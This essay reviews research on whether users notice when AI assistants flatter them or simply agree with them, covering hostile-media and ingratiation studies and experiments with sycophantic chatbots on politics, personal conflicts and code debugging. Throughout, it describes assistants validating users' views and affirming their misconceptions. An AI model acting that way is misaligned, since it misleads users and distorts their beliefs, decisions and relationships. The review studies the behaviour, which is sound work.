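Vallone and colleagues surveyed 160 voters by telephone just before the 1980 presidential election and found that they seldom reported media bias in their own favour. 66% thought the media had been fair, and 89% of those who saw a bias thought it went against their own candidate. Only about six people reported a bias that helped their side. The researchers suggest that some of those who thought the media fair may have been following coverage that favoured their candidate. If so, they judged that coverage fair while in much the same position as users of a sycophantic assistant.

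Later studies support the effect. Krismer's *The Hostile Media Effect* (2020) combined 46 results from 23 studies and found that opposing sides' ratings of the same report differed by 0.67 standard deviations (95% interval 0.42 to 0.93). An earlier meta-analysis of 34 studies, by Hansen and Kim, found a correlation of 0.296, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.62. Krismer criticises its methods, but the two estimates are close. In *Is Bad News Biased?* (2020), Perryman, Foley and Wagner had 863 people read articles reporting election polls. Partisans saw more bias against their candidate when the polls showed him behind.

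The effect has limits. After the 1980 election, Vallone and colleagues asked voters about particular articles and found no general tendency to see bias against their side, apparently because few still cared. An assistant that corrects a user about the boiling point of ethanol probably won't seem prejudiced against her. People can also notice bias they like. *Partisan Differences in Opinionated News Perceptions* reports three online experiments in which audiences saw more bias in opinionated programmes than in ordinary news, but those who agreed with the programme saw less of it than anyone else. This suggests that users will notice some of an assistant's bias in their favour, but less than a neutral reader would.

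Findings about broadcasts may not carry over to a private chat. People in the death-penalty experiment took mixed evidence as support for their views, whereas Vallone's students took mixed coverage as an attack. According to Krismer, Gunther and Schmitt tried to explain this difference by the size of the audience. People may see hostile bias in a television report because it could influence millions of others, but treat a little-read scientific study as support for their own view. A chat has an audience of one, so by this explanation a user might even take a balanced reply as support. But Krismer's meta-analysis found no significant effect of audience size, which makes the explanation doubtful. The content of the message seems to matter more. Kaufhold (2024) tested 1,332 Americans with partisan news channels and partisan content, and found that partisans saw the other side's content as hostile,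 but not the channels.

Knowing more about the subject may not help users much. Among the students in Vallone's study, those who rated their own knowledge highest saw the most bias against their side. An expert can check an assistant's claims, but she also has more material for arguing that the assistant is wrong.

### The bias blind spot

Even people who understand these tendencies seldom recognise them in themselves. Pronin and colleagues described eight common biases to 24 students, who rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 out of 9 and the average American's at 6.75. The gap was smaller (5.05 against 5.85) when students in another class compared themselves with their classmates. There was no gap for procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take, which people can observe in themselves at the time or soon afterwards. A user who accepts a flattering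 answer too easily gets no such evidence of the mistake.

In a second study, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 of them rated themselves better than average overall. They then read that most people overrate themselves in this way. Only 24% of the 79 accepted that they had overrated themselves, while 63% thought their ratings were accurate and 13% thought they had been too modest.

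The third study is the closest to an assistant's flattery. Pairs of students took a bogus test of "social intelligence", and one student in each pair received a high score and the other a low one. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the high scorer thought the test more valid than the low scorer did. Students in these pairs rated how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion of the test, giving their partner 4.30 out of 7 and themselves 3.57. Most of the difference came from the high scorers, who gave their partner 5.00 and themselves 3.67, while low scorers saw almost no difference. Students saw bias more readily in someone who rejected a low score than in someone who welcomed a high one.

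The evidence is not uniform, because the difference was too small to be significant when the researchers asked instead how far each opinion reflected a "self-protective" tendency. The experiment also concerns bias in people. A user could in principle recognise bias in an assistant while denying that it affected her, as the blind spot predicts. Users may well agree that chatbots flatter people and that other users fall for it.

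### The motive a user would suspect

Research on advertising and selling gives more reason for optimism. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed that people learn over their lives how others try to influence them. Once a shopper recognises "that jacket looks wonderful on you" as a sales tactic, she may discount the remark or think less of the salesperson.

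According to Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani's *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge* (2000), people use what they know about persuasion only if an ulterior motive comes to mind and they have enough attention to consider it. In their experiments on sales conversations, both customers and observers used this knowledge when the salesperson's motive was obvious. When it was less obvious, customers who were busy with the conversation considered the salesperson more sincere than observers did, who only had to watch.

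The timing of a compliment can make its motive obvious. In *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*, Main found that consumers complimented before buying took the seller's motive into account and responded negatively. Main's dissertation also presents evidence of a "sinister attribution error", in which people suspect a hidden motive without good reason.

It is harder to see a motive behind an assistant's agreement. When the man asked about Christmas, GPT-4o had nothing to sell him and would gain nothing from his quarrel with his brother. The company behind it might want him to enjoy the conversation and come back, but it took no visible part in the exchange. He might also think of the assistant as a tool with no motives, or suppose it was being polite. Only the company's commercial motive resembles those people learn to suspect in salespeople, and he would have to think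 of it while upset and busy explaining what had happened.

The model therefore predicts that users will seldom notice in an ordinary chat that an assistant is simply agreeing with them, but will notice considerably more often if something draws attention to the company's interest, such as an invitation to subscribe just after a compliment. It also predicts that users will get better at noticing. People had to learn how advertising works, and they can learn that companies train assistants on ratings from users who like agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that frequent users of AI were less easily drawn back to their own views fits this prediction, though it has other explanations.

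### Why targets notice less than observers

Social psychologists use "ingratiation" for anything people do to get someone to like them, including giving compliments, doing favours and agreeing with that person's opinions. Edward Jones, who wrote the first major book on it in 1964, described what became known as the ingratiator's dilemma. The more someone depends on another person, the more reason he has to ingratiate himself, and the more obvious that reason is. Vonk explains in the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* that observers easily recognise flattery from a subordinate to a superior because the dependence alerts them to a motive.

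An assistant largely escapes this dilemma, since it doesn't appear to need anything from the user. Users also lack other clues to insincerity. In an earlier study by Vonk, observers who saw someone being pleasant to a superior suspected a motive, and seeing the same person treat subordinates badly confirmed their suspicion. With an assistant, the corresponding clue would be how it treats the user's opponent, which the user can't see without asking the question again from the opponent's side.

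Gordon's 1996 meta-analysis, *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people rated someone's performance and a significantly larger one on how much they liked the person. Both effects varied with how obvious the attempt was. This suggests that sycophancy will improve how likeable an assistant seems more than how competent it seems.

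People who are flattered generally respond more favourably than observers do, partly because flattery is pleasant to receive. Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023), in *Too Naïve to Lead*, add that most people think well of themselves, so a compliment seems accurate and they see no reason to ask why it was given. An observer gets none of the pleasure and has no particular reason to believe the compliment, so is more likely to wonder about the flatterer's motive. Vonk's entry notes that the flatterer may not be aware of any insincerity either. Jones called this an "autistic conspiracy", in which both people enjoy the conversation and neither has much reason to examine it.

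Campbell and Kirmani's explanation is that targets notice less than observers because they are busier. If that were the only reason, a user who reread the chat the next day would spot the flattery as well as an observer would. If she missed it because she liked it and thought it true, rereading would help less.

Observers can also misjudge whether someone has been fooled by flattery. In studies by Rogers and colleagues, with 4,612 participants in total, observers often concluded that a leader who did favours for a flatterer had naively believed the flattery, although the leader might have understood the motive. Someone who reads another person's chat with an AI assistant may be just as quick to assume that the user was fooled.

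Observers can also dislike a flatterer for reasons unrelated to honesty. Chan and Sengupta found in *Observing flattery* that people who watched someone else receive an apparently sincere compliment compared themselves with the recipient. They could have a positive opinion of the flatterer on reflection even when their spontaneous reaction wasn't positive. According to HKUST (2016), the Hong Kong university where the research took place, envy caused this reaction, and the observers also disliked the person who received the compliment. A reader probably won't envy a stranger whom a chatbot compliments, but an observer's low opinion of a flatterer still doesn't prove that she detected insincerity.

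### Recognising flattery and resisting it

A person can recognise flattery and still be influenced by it. In Vonk's experiments with college students, participants generally liked the people who complimented them, whether or not they thought the compliments were true, according to a summary in the trade publication ISHN (*Flattery may get you somewhere with employees*).

Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested this in 2010 with flattery that hardly anyone could take as sincere. Participants read a leaflet in which a department store praised their sense of fashion, although the leaflet's author had never met them and the store obviously wanted customers (HKUST, 2010). Those who had five seconds to answer each question rated the store much more favourably, including for sincerity, than those who had unlimited time. Chan and Sengupta concluded that people immediately react favourably and then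 correct that reaction when they have time to think, but that the first reaction persists alongside the correction.

To see which of the two would guide behaviour, the researchers let participants choose a coupon for either the flattering store or one whose leaflet contained no flattery. Of those who chose straight away, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who chose three days later. The correction seems to have faded while the good impression lasted. In another experiment, reading that the store had high prices and a limited range lowered participants' considered opinion of it but not their immediate reaction.

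Some of this research was small. One study had 55 students, according to HKUST, and people care much less about a fictional shop than about advice on a marriage. But if the result carries over to AI assistants, a user might dismiss a compliment as flattery, rate the assistant as insincere, and still prefer to consult it the following week. Asking her immediately after the chat would show that she had noticed the flattery, but not its later influence.

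Chan and Sengupta also found that the leaflet did not sway participants who had first written about one of their own good qualities. This supports the explanation that flattery works by satisfying a wish to think well of oneself, since these participants had already satisfied that wish. A user who asks an assistant whether she has ruined a friendship is doubting herself, so she should be unusually receptive to flattery.

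These experiments concern flattery, and sycophantic agreement may have a different effect. A compliment leaves people with a good feeling towards the person who gave it. An assistant that agrees with a user also leaves her with a conclusion she already held, such as "my brother was unreasonable", and she may not connect that conclusion with the assistant at all. If she doesn't, discounting the assistant's opinion would do little to change her mind.

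### Lie detection and a speaker that may not be lying

People are poor at telling lies from truth by watching or listening. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, combined the judgements of 24,483 people who had no special equipment or training. These people were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly identified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

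These figures mean that a person's suspicion is weak evidence of a lie. People judged 47% of lies and 39% of true statements to be lies. If half of all statements are lies, the probability that a statement judged to be a lie really is one is 0.47 / (0.47 + 0.39), or about 55%. The paired test was much more informative, raising the probability from 50% to 92%.

Timothy Levine's truth-default theory (2014) explains why people tolerate this. Most statements are honest, so believing them is usually right. If one statement in ten were a lie, someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time, while someone who judged as Bond and DePaulo's participants did would be right about 60% of the time. According to Levine, people don't normally consider whether a statement is true until something triggers suspicion, such as an apparent motive to lie, a contradiction or information from someone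 else. They usually catch lies through evidence they find later, not from the liar's manner.

A liar tries to make the listener believe something the liar does not believe. It is contested whether a language model does this when it agrees with a user, and sycophantic agreement is sometimes true. Human liars may hesitate or contradict themselves because they are concealing what they believe, but an assistant that has learnt to agree may not show these signs, since it may not be concealing anything comparable. A user who looks for signs of deceit may therefore find none and wrongly conclude that the answer is impartial.

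Truth-default theory applies more easily to AI assistants because it describes the listener, who can believe by default regardless of what the source intends. An assistant also offers fewer triggers for suspicion than a person would, since it has no obvious motive and its agreement doesn't contradict anything the user already thinks. She would need an outside trigger, such as a friend's reaction or an inconsistent answer in another chat.

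Believing an assistant by default may also serve a user well most of the time. In Anthropic's sample, a user who never suspected sycophancy would have been right in 91% of conversations about personal guidance, but in only 75% of those about relationships. The risk is that users learn to trust an assistant on topics where it is reliable and keep trusting it on topics where it isn't.

### Flattery and arguments from computers

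Most of this research is about how people respond to other people, and users might respond differently to a machine. B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass tested this in *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), in which 41 people worked on a task with a computer that gave feedback. One group believed the computer's praise reflected their work, another knew it didn't, and a third received plain feedback without praise. The people who knew the praise was meaningless still felt better, thought they had performed better and liked the computer more than those who got plain feedback. They responded similarly to the group who thought the praise was sincere.

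The groups had about 14 people each, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between praise that people believed and praise they knew to be empty. It also had no human flatterer for comparison. But participants didn't have to work out whether the praise was empty, because the experimenters had told them the truth about it. Like Chan and Sengupta's results, this suggests that flattery still affects people who recognize it, even when it comes from a source that nobody could suspect of wanting to be liked.

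In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages shifted support by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far people changed their minds or how accurate they thought the message was.

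So people did not noticeably discount an argument for coming from an AI, and they did not give it extra credit for impartiality either. In the persuasion knowledge model's terms, the label identified a source but not a motive. Everyone also read a message written in advance, without regard to their opinions. The experiment did not test how people would respond to a label reading "this assistant tends to agree with whoever is asking," which would give them quite different information.

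### The predictions

- Users will rate an assistant that agrees with them as more objective than one that gives both sides, especially on questions they care about. Hostile media research predicts that a balanced answer will look slanted against them. Gunther and Schmitt's account predicts that it won't in a private chat.
- Observers will detect sycophancy more often than targets. If targets miss it because they are busy, rereading the chat should close the gap, but if they miss it because they enjoy agreement, much of the gap should remain.
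- Reminding users of a company's motive will increase detection, while telling them only that they are talking to an AI will not.
- The persuasion knowledge model predicts that users will become more suspicious as they learn how assistants work. Truth-default theory suggests that a long run of reliable answers could keep them trusting.
- Users will notice lavish praise more easily than quiet agreement. The persuasion knowledge model predicts that they will then think less of the assistant, whereas the experiments of Vonk, Chan and Sengupta, and Fogg and Nass suggest that much of its appeal will survive.

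## Experiments in which users rate an agreeing assistant as objective

Hostile media research predicts that users will see bias in an assistant that argues with them and overlook it in one that agrees. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found this pattern in three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants who discussed politics with a sycophantic chatbot thought it was unbiased, while those whose chatbot challenged them thought it was highly biased. Experiments on personal conflicts and on programming help also suggest that many users don't notice sycophancy. None of these experiments directly tested whether people can detect it.

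### Agreement and disagreement about politics

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes experiments by Rathje and colleagues. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group's chatbot had instructions to validate and affirm the participant's view of gun control, and another's had instructions to question that view and open the participant up to alternatives. A third group discussed gun control with a chatbot that had no special instructions, and a control group talked to GPT-4o about owning dogs and cats. Participants rated their support for gun control, and how certain they were, before and after the chat. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, the newer GPT-5, and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

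The conversations about pets are a good baseline for changes in attitude because they show how much people's answers drift when nobody has discussed the topic with them. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable chatbots did the opposite. But a chatbot that talks about dogs takes no side on gun control, so it is a poor baseline for ratings of bias. The chatbot without instructions is better for that purpose, since it discussed the same topic and is closer to what people normally use.

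In one sense the validating and challenging chatbots were equally biased, because the position of each depended on the participant's. A supporter and an opponent of gun control would have heard opposite things from the validating chatbot, and likewise from the challenging one. A paired test would reveal the bias in either chatbot, but participants generally saw bias only when the chatbot argued against their views.

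The participants may have been right about the challenging chatbot. ChatGPT users expect it to be agreeable, so if a chatbot keeps questioning their views, they might suspect that somebody told it to. An agreeable chatbot behaves as expected, so they have no reason to wonder about its instructions. The ratings show that users notice a chatbot's slant more readily when it challenges them than when it agrees with them, but not whether the cause is vanity or familiarity.

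In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated the effects of facts from those of validation, using 1,183 people and three models (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini). Some of the sycophantic chatbots gave participants facts about the topic, while others only validated their views. The researchers divided the disagreeable chatbots the same way. They found that the sycophantic chatbots' effect on how extreme and certain people became came from one-sided facts, while their effect on how much people enjoyed the chat came from validation.

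Validation is probably easier to notice than a one-sided choice of facts. A user who discounts a chatbot's praise for her opinions corrects for what made the chat pleasant, but not for the choice of facts that changed her mind. To correct for that, she would have to work out which facts the chatbot left out, and the simulations by Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is hard even for an ideal reasoner.

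The sycophantic chatbots also increased people's tendency to see themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. If this effect lasts beyond the chat, sycophancy could become harder to detect the longer it continues, because overconfident people find constant agreement less suspicious.

### Approval and disapproval of people's own conduct

Gun control has no agreed answer, so it is hard to say which of those chatbots answered better. Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments using disputes in which a crowd had already judged the user to be in the wrong. Participants imagined they had posted one of four disputes on r/AmITheAsshole. One was the pregnancy announcement at Christmas. In another, a mother called her sister delusional for expecting her 16-year-old niece to cook dinner. In a third, a 15-year-old girl told her mother at a family dinner that her aunt was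 the one who had really raised her. In the last, a wealthy relative gave a cousin's teenage daughter a Cartier ring and a designer bag, and the girl's mother was furious because her own gifts to her daughter had cost less.

Each participant read either GPT-4o's original reply, which approved of what the poster had done, or the rewritten one, which disapproved. They then wrote a few sentences about the reply, as well as a message to the other person in the dispute. Finally, they rated the adviser, how far they themselves were in the right, and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

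In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers recruited 1,713 people but kept only those who had experienced something very similar to one of four examples, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party. They told one version of the assistant to view the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to view them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They told both to be polite, respectful and empathetic.

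The table gives the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on a scale from 1 to 7 (0 to 7 for trust). All effects are statistically significant.

| Rating | Vignettes, varying the tone (804 people) | Vignettes, varying the stated source (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
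| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, people rated themselves at about 5.2 on the scale of being in the right when the assistant approved of them, and about 4.2 when it disapproved. The scale's midpoint is 4, so disapproval left people roughly undecided about whether they were in the right. In an exploratory analysis of the messages people wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after disapproval, and 50% did after approval. The effects on being in the right and on repair were smaller in the live chat than in the vignettes, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about their own quarrels.

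Cheng and colleagues also had ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 write the next reply at each turn of the same conversations. Both endorsed the users' actions nearly as often as the sycophantic version did. The approving assistant was therefore realistic, but most people don't use anything like the disapproving one. The effects in the table are differences between an approving assistant and a condemning one. They don't show how far an ordinary assistant would move someone from the opinion she would have reached without it.

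The first vignette experiment also varied the tone of the replies. Half sounded like a machine and half like a close friend, with phrases such as "Hey there". The first column of the table covers the machine-like replies. When the replies were friendly, the assistant's approval had almost no effect on people's trust in its integrity, but it still raised their belief that they were in the right by about 2 points. Trust ratings therefore seem to be a poor guide to whether a sycophantic reply has changed someone's mind.

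### What the objectivity ratings measured

In the second vignette experiment, Cheng and colleagues told half the participants that the reply came from an AI and half that it came from a person, although the text was the same. They also asked how objective the adviser was. They used the answers to find out who was influenced most, not to compare how objective the approving and disapproving replies seemed. The article therefore doesn't report that people found the two equally objective.

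Cheng and colleagues conclude that seeing an adviser as objective amplifies the effect of sycophancy. The gap between people who received approval and those who received disapproval widened as ratings of the adviser's objectivity rose, both in their belief that they were in the right (an interaction of 0.72) and in their willingness to repair (−0.52). The conclusion is plausible, since people have more reason to accept a verdict they believe to be impartial.

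But the same pattern could arise if being persuaded makes people think an adviser is objective. Suppose half the participants accept whatever verdict they read, then call the adviser objective because they think it got the answer right. They put themselves at 6 after approval and at 2 after disapproval. The other half ignore the verdict, put themselves at 4 either way and call the adviser biased. People who think the adviser is objective would then put themselves 4 points higher after approval than after disapproval, and the rest would show no difference, even though believing the adviser was objective influenced nobody. The researchers could test which explanation is right by randomly telling some participants that an adviser is impartial before they read its verdict.

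The researchers did assign the source at random, so the evidence about the AI label is stronger. People who thought the adviser was an AI, rather than a human, scored 1.09 points lower on trust in its integrity and 0.56 points lower on trust in its competence. They also rated the reply's quality 0.64 points lower and were less likely to want to use the adviser again. But the label had no significant effect on whether they felt in the right or wanted to repair the relationship, and approval was not significantly less influential when it came from an AI. With about 200 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could have missed a reduction in that influence of perhaps half a point, but not a reduction large enough to cancel an effect of 1.5 points.

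Gallegos and colleagues also found that messages about public policy persuaded people just as well with an AI label. One explanation is that people distrust AI in general but still find its arguments convincing. For example, if the reply gives the man who announced the pregnancy a reason to think he acted thoughtfully, he would find that reason equally good whether a person or an AI wrote it.

The best-known figures on perceived objectivity come from participants' free comments. The researchers had GPT-4o identify comments that described the assistant as objective, fair, unbiased or not simply siding with the user. These made up 7% of comments about the sycophantic assistant and 8% of those about the disapproving one, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.18). Cheng and colleagues nonetheless write in *Science* that participants "frequently" described sycophantic models as objective,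 fair or honest.

The other 93% might have thought the assistant was biased, thought it was objective, or not considered the matter. In the vignette experiments, people were asked to write how they might feel and act after reading the reply, which gave them little reason to mention neutrality. The comments show that some people praise a sycophantic assistant for its fairness. One comment, which the researchers included as an example in GPT-4o's instructions, thanked the AI for "helpful guidance free from bias". But the similar percentages don't establish that the average participant considered the two assistants equally objective.

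### Students who used two chatbots

In the experiments by Rathje and Cheng, each participant talked to only one assistant. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, 24 undergraduates used both a sycophantic chatbot and a more candid one, and spent 10 to 15 minutes with each. They had to debug two small machine-learning programs, in each of which the researchers had put four conceptual errors. The students knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts, and 15 used AI chatbots every day.

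Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A separate model, which knew what the errors were, read each question and listed the student's likely beliefs and misconceptions, and both chatbots received this list. The sycophantic one was also told to affirm the student's beliefs, even flawed ones, and never to correct them. The candid one had no such instructions and tended to correct misconceptions without being told to. The researchers encouraged students to write down their own theories and share them with the chatbot, because a question like "tell me what's wrong with the code" gives a chatbot no opinion to agree with.

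Before the experiment, the researchers tested how the chatbots differed, using 80 questions that contained a mistaken belief. A model acting as judge rated the sycophantic chatbot's answer more validating 90% of the time and the candid chatbot's answer more accurate 68% of the time. On open-ended questions without a mistaken belief, the two did not differ significantly.

With the candid chatbot, students made 49% of the possible improvement in their program's performance on new data, compared with 5% with the sycophantic one (p = 0.003). They asked both chatbots similar questions and relied on them about equally, but they followed bad advice from the sycophantic one more often. One student asked it a question based on a misconception, received irrelevant code that seemed to confirm the idea, and spent several turns trying to make the code run. The student later said, "when I don't know, I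 just follow the chatbot".

Students did not rate the sycophantic and candid chatbots significantly differently on how helpful, reliable or enjoyable they were. But they rated the candid chatbot higher for helping them consider alternative ideas (p = 0.02). They also felt more engaged with it and thought they had improved their program more (both p = 0.04). The researchers tested eight ratings, so any one of these differences could be due to chance. Still, the differences suggest that students noticed some consequences of sycophancy, even though they didn't rate the sycophantic chatbot as significantly less reliable.

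In an interview afterwards, the researchers asked the 24 students to compare the two chatbots, without telling them whether there was any difference. Seven described something related to sycophancy, such as one chatbot agreeing more or offering fewer alternatives. Another five noticed other differences, such as in formatting, tone or depth of explanation, and the remaining twelve noticed none. The widely quoted figure of 71% combines the last two groups, 17 students in all. The paper's introduction describes all 17 as detecting no differences, but this is true of only 12 of them.

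The line between these groups is also unclear. One student whom the researchers counted as noticing only a difference in tone said that the candid chatbot "focuses more on the truth and reality". Another, counted as having noticed the sycophancy, said that the sycophantic chatbot had "just validated" ideas but that this might have been due to the prompts. Many students at first saw no difference, then came up with some when the interviewer probed.

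Several students blamed themselves. One thought they had done poorly with the sycophantic chatbot because they asked irrelevant questions, and another thought it had offered no alternatives because the questions weren't open-ended enough. These explanations are reasonable, since the wording of a prompt affects the answer and the students had worked on a different program with each chatbot. The second student was partly right, because the sycophantic chatbot behaved much like the candid one when the question contained no theory to agree with. An ordinary user has less evidence than these students, since she has no second chatbot for comparison.

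Knowing about sycophancy in general did not seem to help students much to notice it in the experiment. When the interviewer asked about chatbots in everyday life, twelve students described them giving inconsistent answers in order to agree. Only four of them were among the seven who had described the sycophancy in the experiment. The student who blamed irrelevant questions was one of the other eight, and said that agreement from a chatbot "makes me take things with a grain of salt". This resembles the bias blind spot, in which people overlook their own biases, although here students overlooked the chatbot's.

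Students who used chatbots more often were also less affected by the sycophantic one, judging by how confident they were in correct statements about the program afterwards. But frequent use did not predict whether a student would describe the sycophancy. Habits such as asking for alternatives may have protected these students without their recognising the sycophancy. Data from 24 people can't rule out that frequent use helps people notice it.

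The sample of 24 also makes the main result imprecise. If seven of the 24 students noticed, the share among similar students could plausibly be from 15% to 49%. The researchers chose the sample size to give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations between the chatbots. They would have missed a difference of 0.3 standard deviations about seven times in ten, so the similar reliability ratings don't mean that students found the chatbots equally reliable.

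*Invisible Saboteurs* also mentions two limitations with opposite implications. Fifteen minutes may be too short to learn a chatbot's habits, so more students might have noticed with longer use. But the list of misconceptions made the candid chatbot correct students more than an ordinary assistant would, which exaggerated the contrast. If most students missed a contrast that strong, they would probably miss a weaker one in the same amount of time.

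### Whether equal ratings mean that users can't tell

Even if a large survey found that users rated an approving assistant and a disapproving one as equally objective, that wouldn't prove they failed to notice the sycophancy, because the disapproving assistant wasn't objective either. It had instructions to find the user in the wrong before it had heard the story. In the live chats, the researchers had deliberately chosen conflicts in which reasonable people could support either side, so condemning the user was no more impartial than approving, and a participant who gave both assistants the same rating would have been right. News coverage has sometimes missed this. The Star's *Seeking a sounding board beware the eager to please chatbot* (2026), for example, described the disapproving assistant as "a more impartial model".

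Approving and disapproving assistants can also get equal average ratings for objectivity even when many users detect the sycophancy. Suppose a neutral assistant would score 5.5 out of 7. If a third of the approving assistant's users notice that it is simply agreeing with them and rate it two points lower, its average falls to about 4.8. If a third of the disapproving assistant's users feel that it is prejudiced against them and also take off two points, its average falls to about 4.8 too. A comparison with the neutral assistant would have revealed both drops.

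Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, because people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. This is understandable if someone describes a quarrel and the assistant offers tips without questioning the story. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues did include a neutral condition in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, which reports five experiments with 3,075 people. They compared a sycophantic assistant with one that presented several perspectives without explicitly agreeing or disagreeing, and gave both the same instructions on tone. In two of the experiments, they added an assistant that challenged the user. Participants' perceptions and an analysis of the replies confirmed that each assistant had behaved as intended. This suggests that people can perceive agreement when researchers ask about it, but perceiving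 agreement is easier than recognising that it is unwarranted.

People would probably still prefer a sycophantic assistant if the alternative were a neutral one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an objective assistant with an ordinary one and two that were sycophantic to different degrees. Participants rated the objective assistant as less respectful than any of the others, giving it 3.66 out of 5 on average compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic. So people seem to mark down assistants even when those assistants don't condemn them. But a user could find an assistant slightly rude and still think it perfectly fair, so these ratings don't show how objective participants thought each assistant was.

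The wording of the rating question also matters. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) used a single item that asked people to rate "how objective the AI chatbot's responses seemed". One person might take "objective" to mean that the assistant stuck to the facts she gave it, and another that it would have reached the same verdict whoever asked. A sycophantic reply could be objective in the first sense if it made up nothing about what happened. Impersonal wording can also make an agreeing answer seem neutral. People who give a high rating may therefore be judging how the reply reads rather than whether it depended on the user's opinion.

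Rathje's result avoids part of this problem because participants rated the two kinds of chatbot very differently, which insensitive questions or careless participants could not explain. It shows that users apply the idea of bias unevenly, and it is the best evidence among these experiments that agreement makes users less suspicious of an assistant. But a user who says that an agreeing chatbot is unbiased may know that it agreed with her and think the evidence justified it. If she is mistaken, she would be mistaken about gun control or about what the chatbot tells other people.

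All three sets of experiments also lack an honest assistant that happens to agree with the user, so they can't show whether users distinguish sycophancy from honest agreement. If 60% of users call a sycophantic assistant biased, and only 10% say the same of an honest assistant that agrees with them, they can tell the two apart fairly well. But if 60% call the honest assistant biased too, they are merely suspicious of agreement. Low figures, such as the seven students who described the sycophancy, need the same comparison, because some students might describe an honest chatbot that way too.

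The experiments are better evidence about what users do without prompting than about what they are able to do. Nobody told participants that the assistant might side with them or rewarded them for finding out. To test their ability, researchers could explain sycophancy to people, show them conversations with both kinds of assistant, including some in which the user is right, and pay them for each conversation they classify correctly. Results no better than chance would be strong evidence that people can't detect sycophancy from the conversation. If people did well, the equal ratings would mean only that they don't usually look for it.

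## When people do notice, and what noticing changes

When researchers ask about sycophancy directly, most people can tell a chatbot that agrees with everything from one that argues, and some users notice it on their own. But many of those who notice keep using the assistant much as before.

### Readers of other people's conversations

Rehani and colleagues found the largest effect while developing a questionnaire to measure social sycophancy without a correct answer to check against. They started with 30 statements based on dictionary definitions and earlier research, and narrowed them to eight. Each participant read one conversation between a user and a chatbot, then rated the chatbot on each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the second and third studies, some chatbots had instructions to agree and flatter, and the others had instructions to challenge the user's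 views.

In the second study, 291 readers gave the sycophantic chatbots an average score of 4.09 and the challenging ones 2.70. The gap is 2.32 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random reader of a sycophantic chat would give a higher score than a random reader of a challenging one about 95% of the time. In the third study, with 295 new readers and different conversations, the gap was 1.57 standard deviations, which lowers that probability to about 87%.

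The comparison was easy, though. Two of the eight statements are about whether the chatbot disagreed with A's points or questioned A's assumptions, and a reader can answer both by looking for an objection in the text. Readers didn't have to judge whether the agreement was warranted or guess what the chatbot would have told a user with the opposite opinion. An honest assistant that agreed with a user because she was right would also score highly for agreement. Ordinary chatbots may be harder to tell apart than these were. In the first study, where the chatbots weren't told to agree or argue, readers reported so little disagreement that the researchers dropped the statements about it from that analysis.

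The eight statements fall into three groups, called factors. People who rate a chatbot highly on one statement in a group tend to rate it highly on the others. For each factor, the table gives the gap between the two kinds of chatbot in the second study, and the correlations with trust and liking in the second and third studies. Liking means agreement with statements such as "I think B could be a friend of mine".

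| Factor | What the statements cover | Gap (standard deviations) | Correlation with trust | Correlation with liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Supporting A's view, not disagreeing, not questioning assumptions | 2.17 | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.05 |
| Obsequiousness | Excessive flattery, eagerness to please, trying to get in A's good graces | 1.85 | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.20, −0.27 |
| Excitement | Enthusiasm about the conversation and about talking to A | 0.46 | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.28, 0.31 |

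Readers trusted and liked fawning chatbots less and enthusiastic ones more, while agreement made no difference. On the scale as a whole, these effects mostly cancel out, leaving correlations with trust of only −0.08 and −0.11. A company that wanted its assistant to agree with users without losing their trust could therefore keep the enthusiasm and cut the fawning. However, the correlations don't prove that fawning causes distrust. "Excessive" is already a criticism, so a reader who disliked a chatbot for some other reason might be quicker to call its praise excessive.

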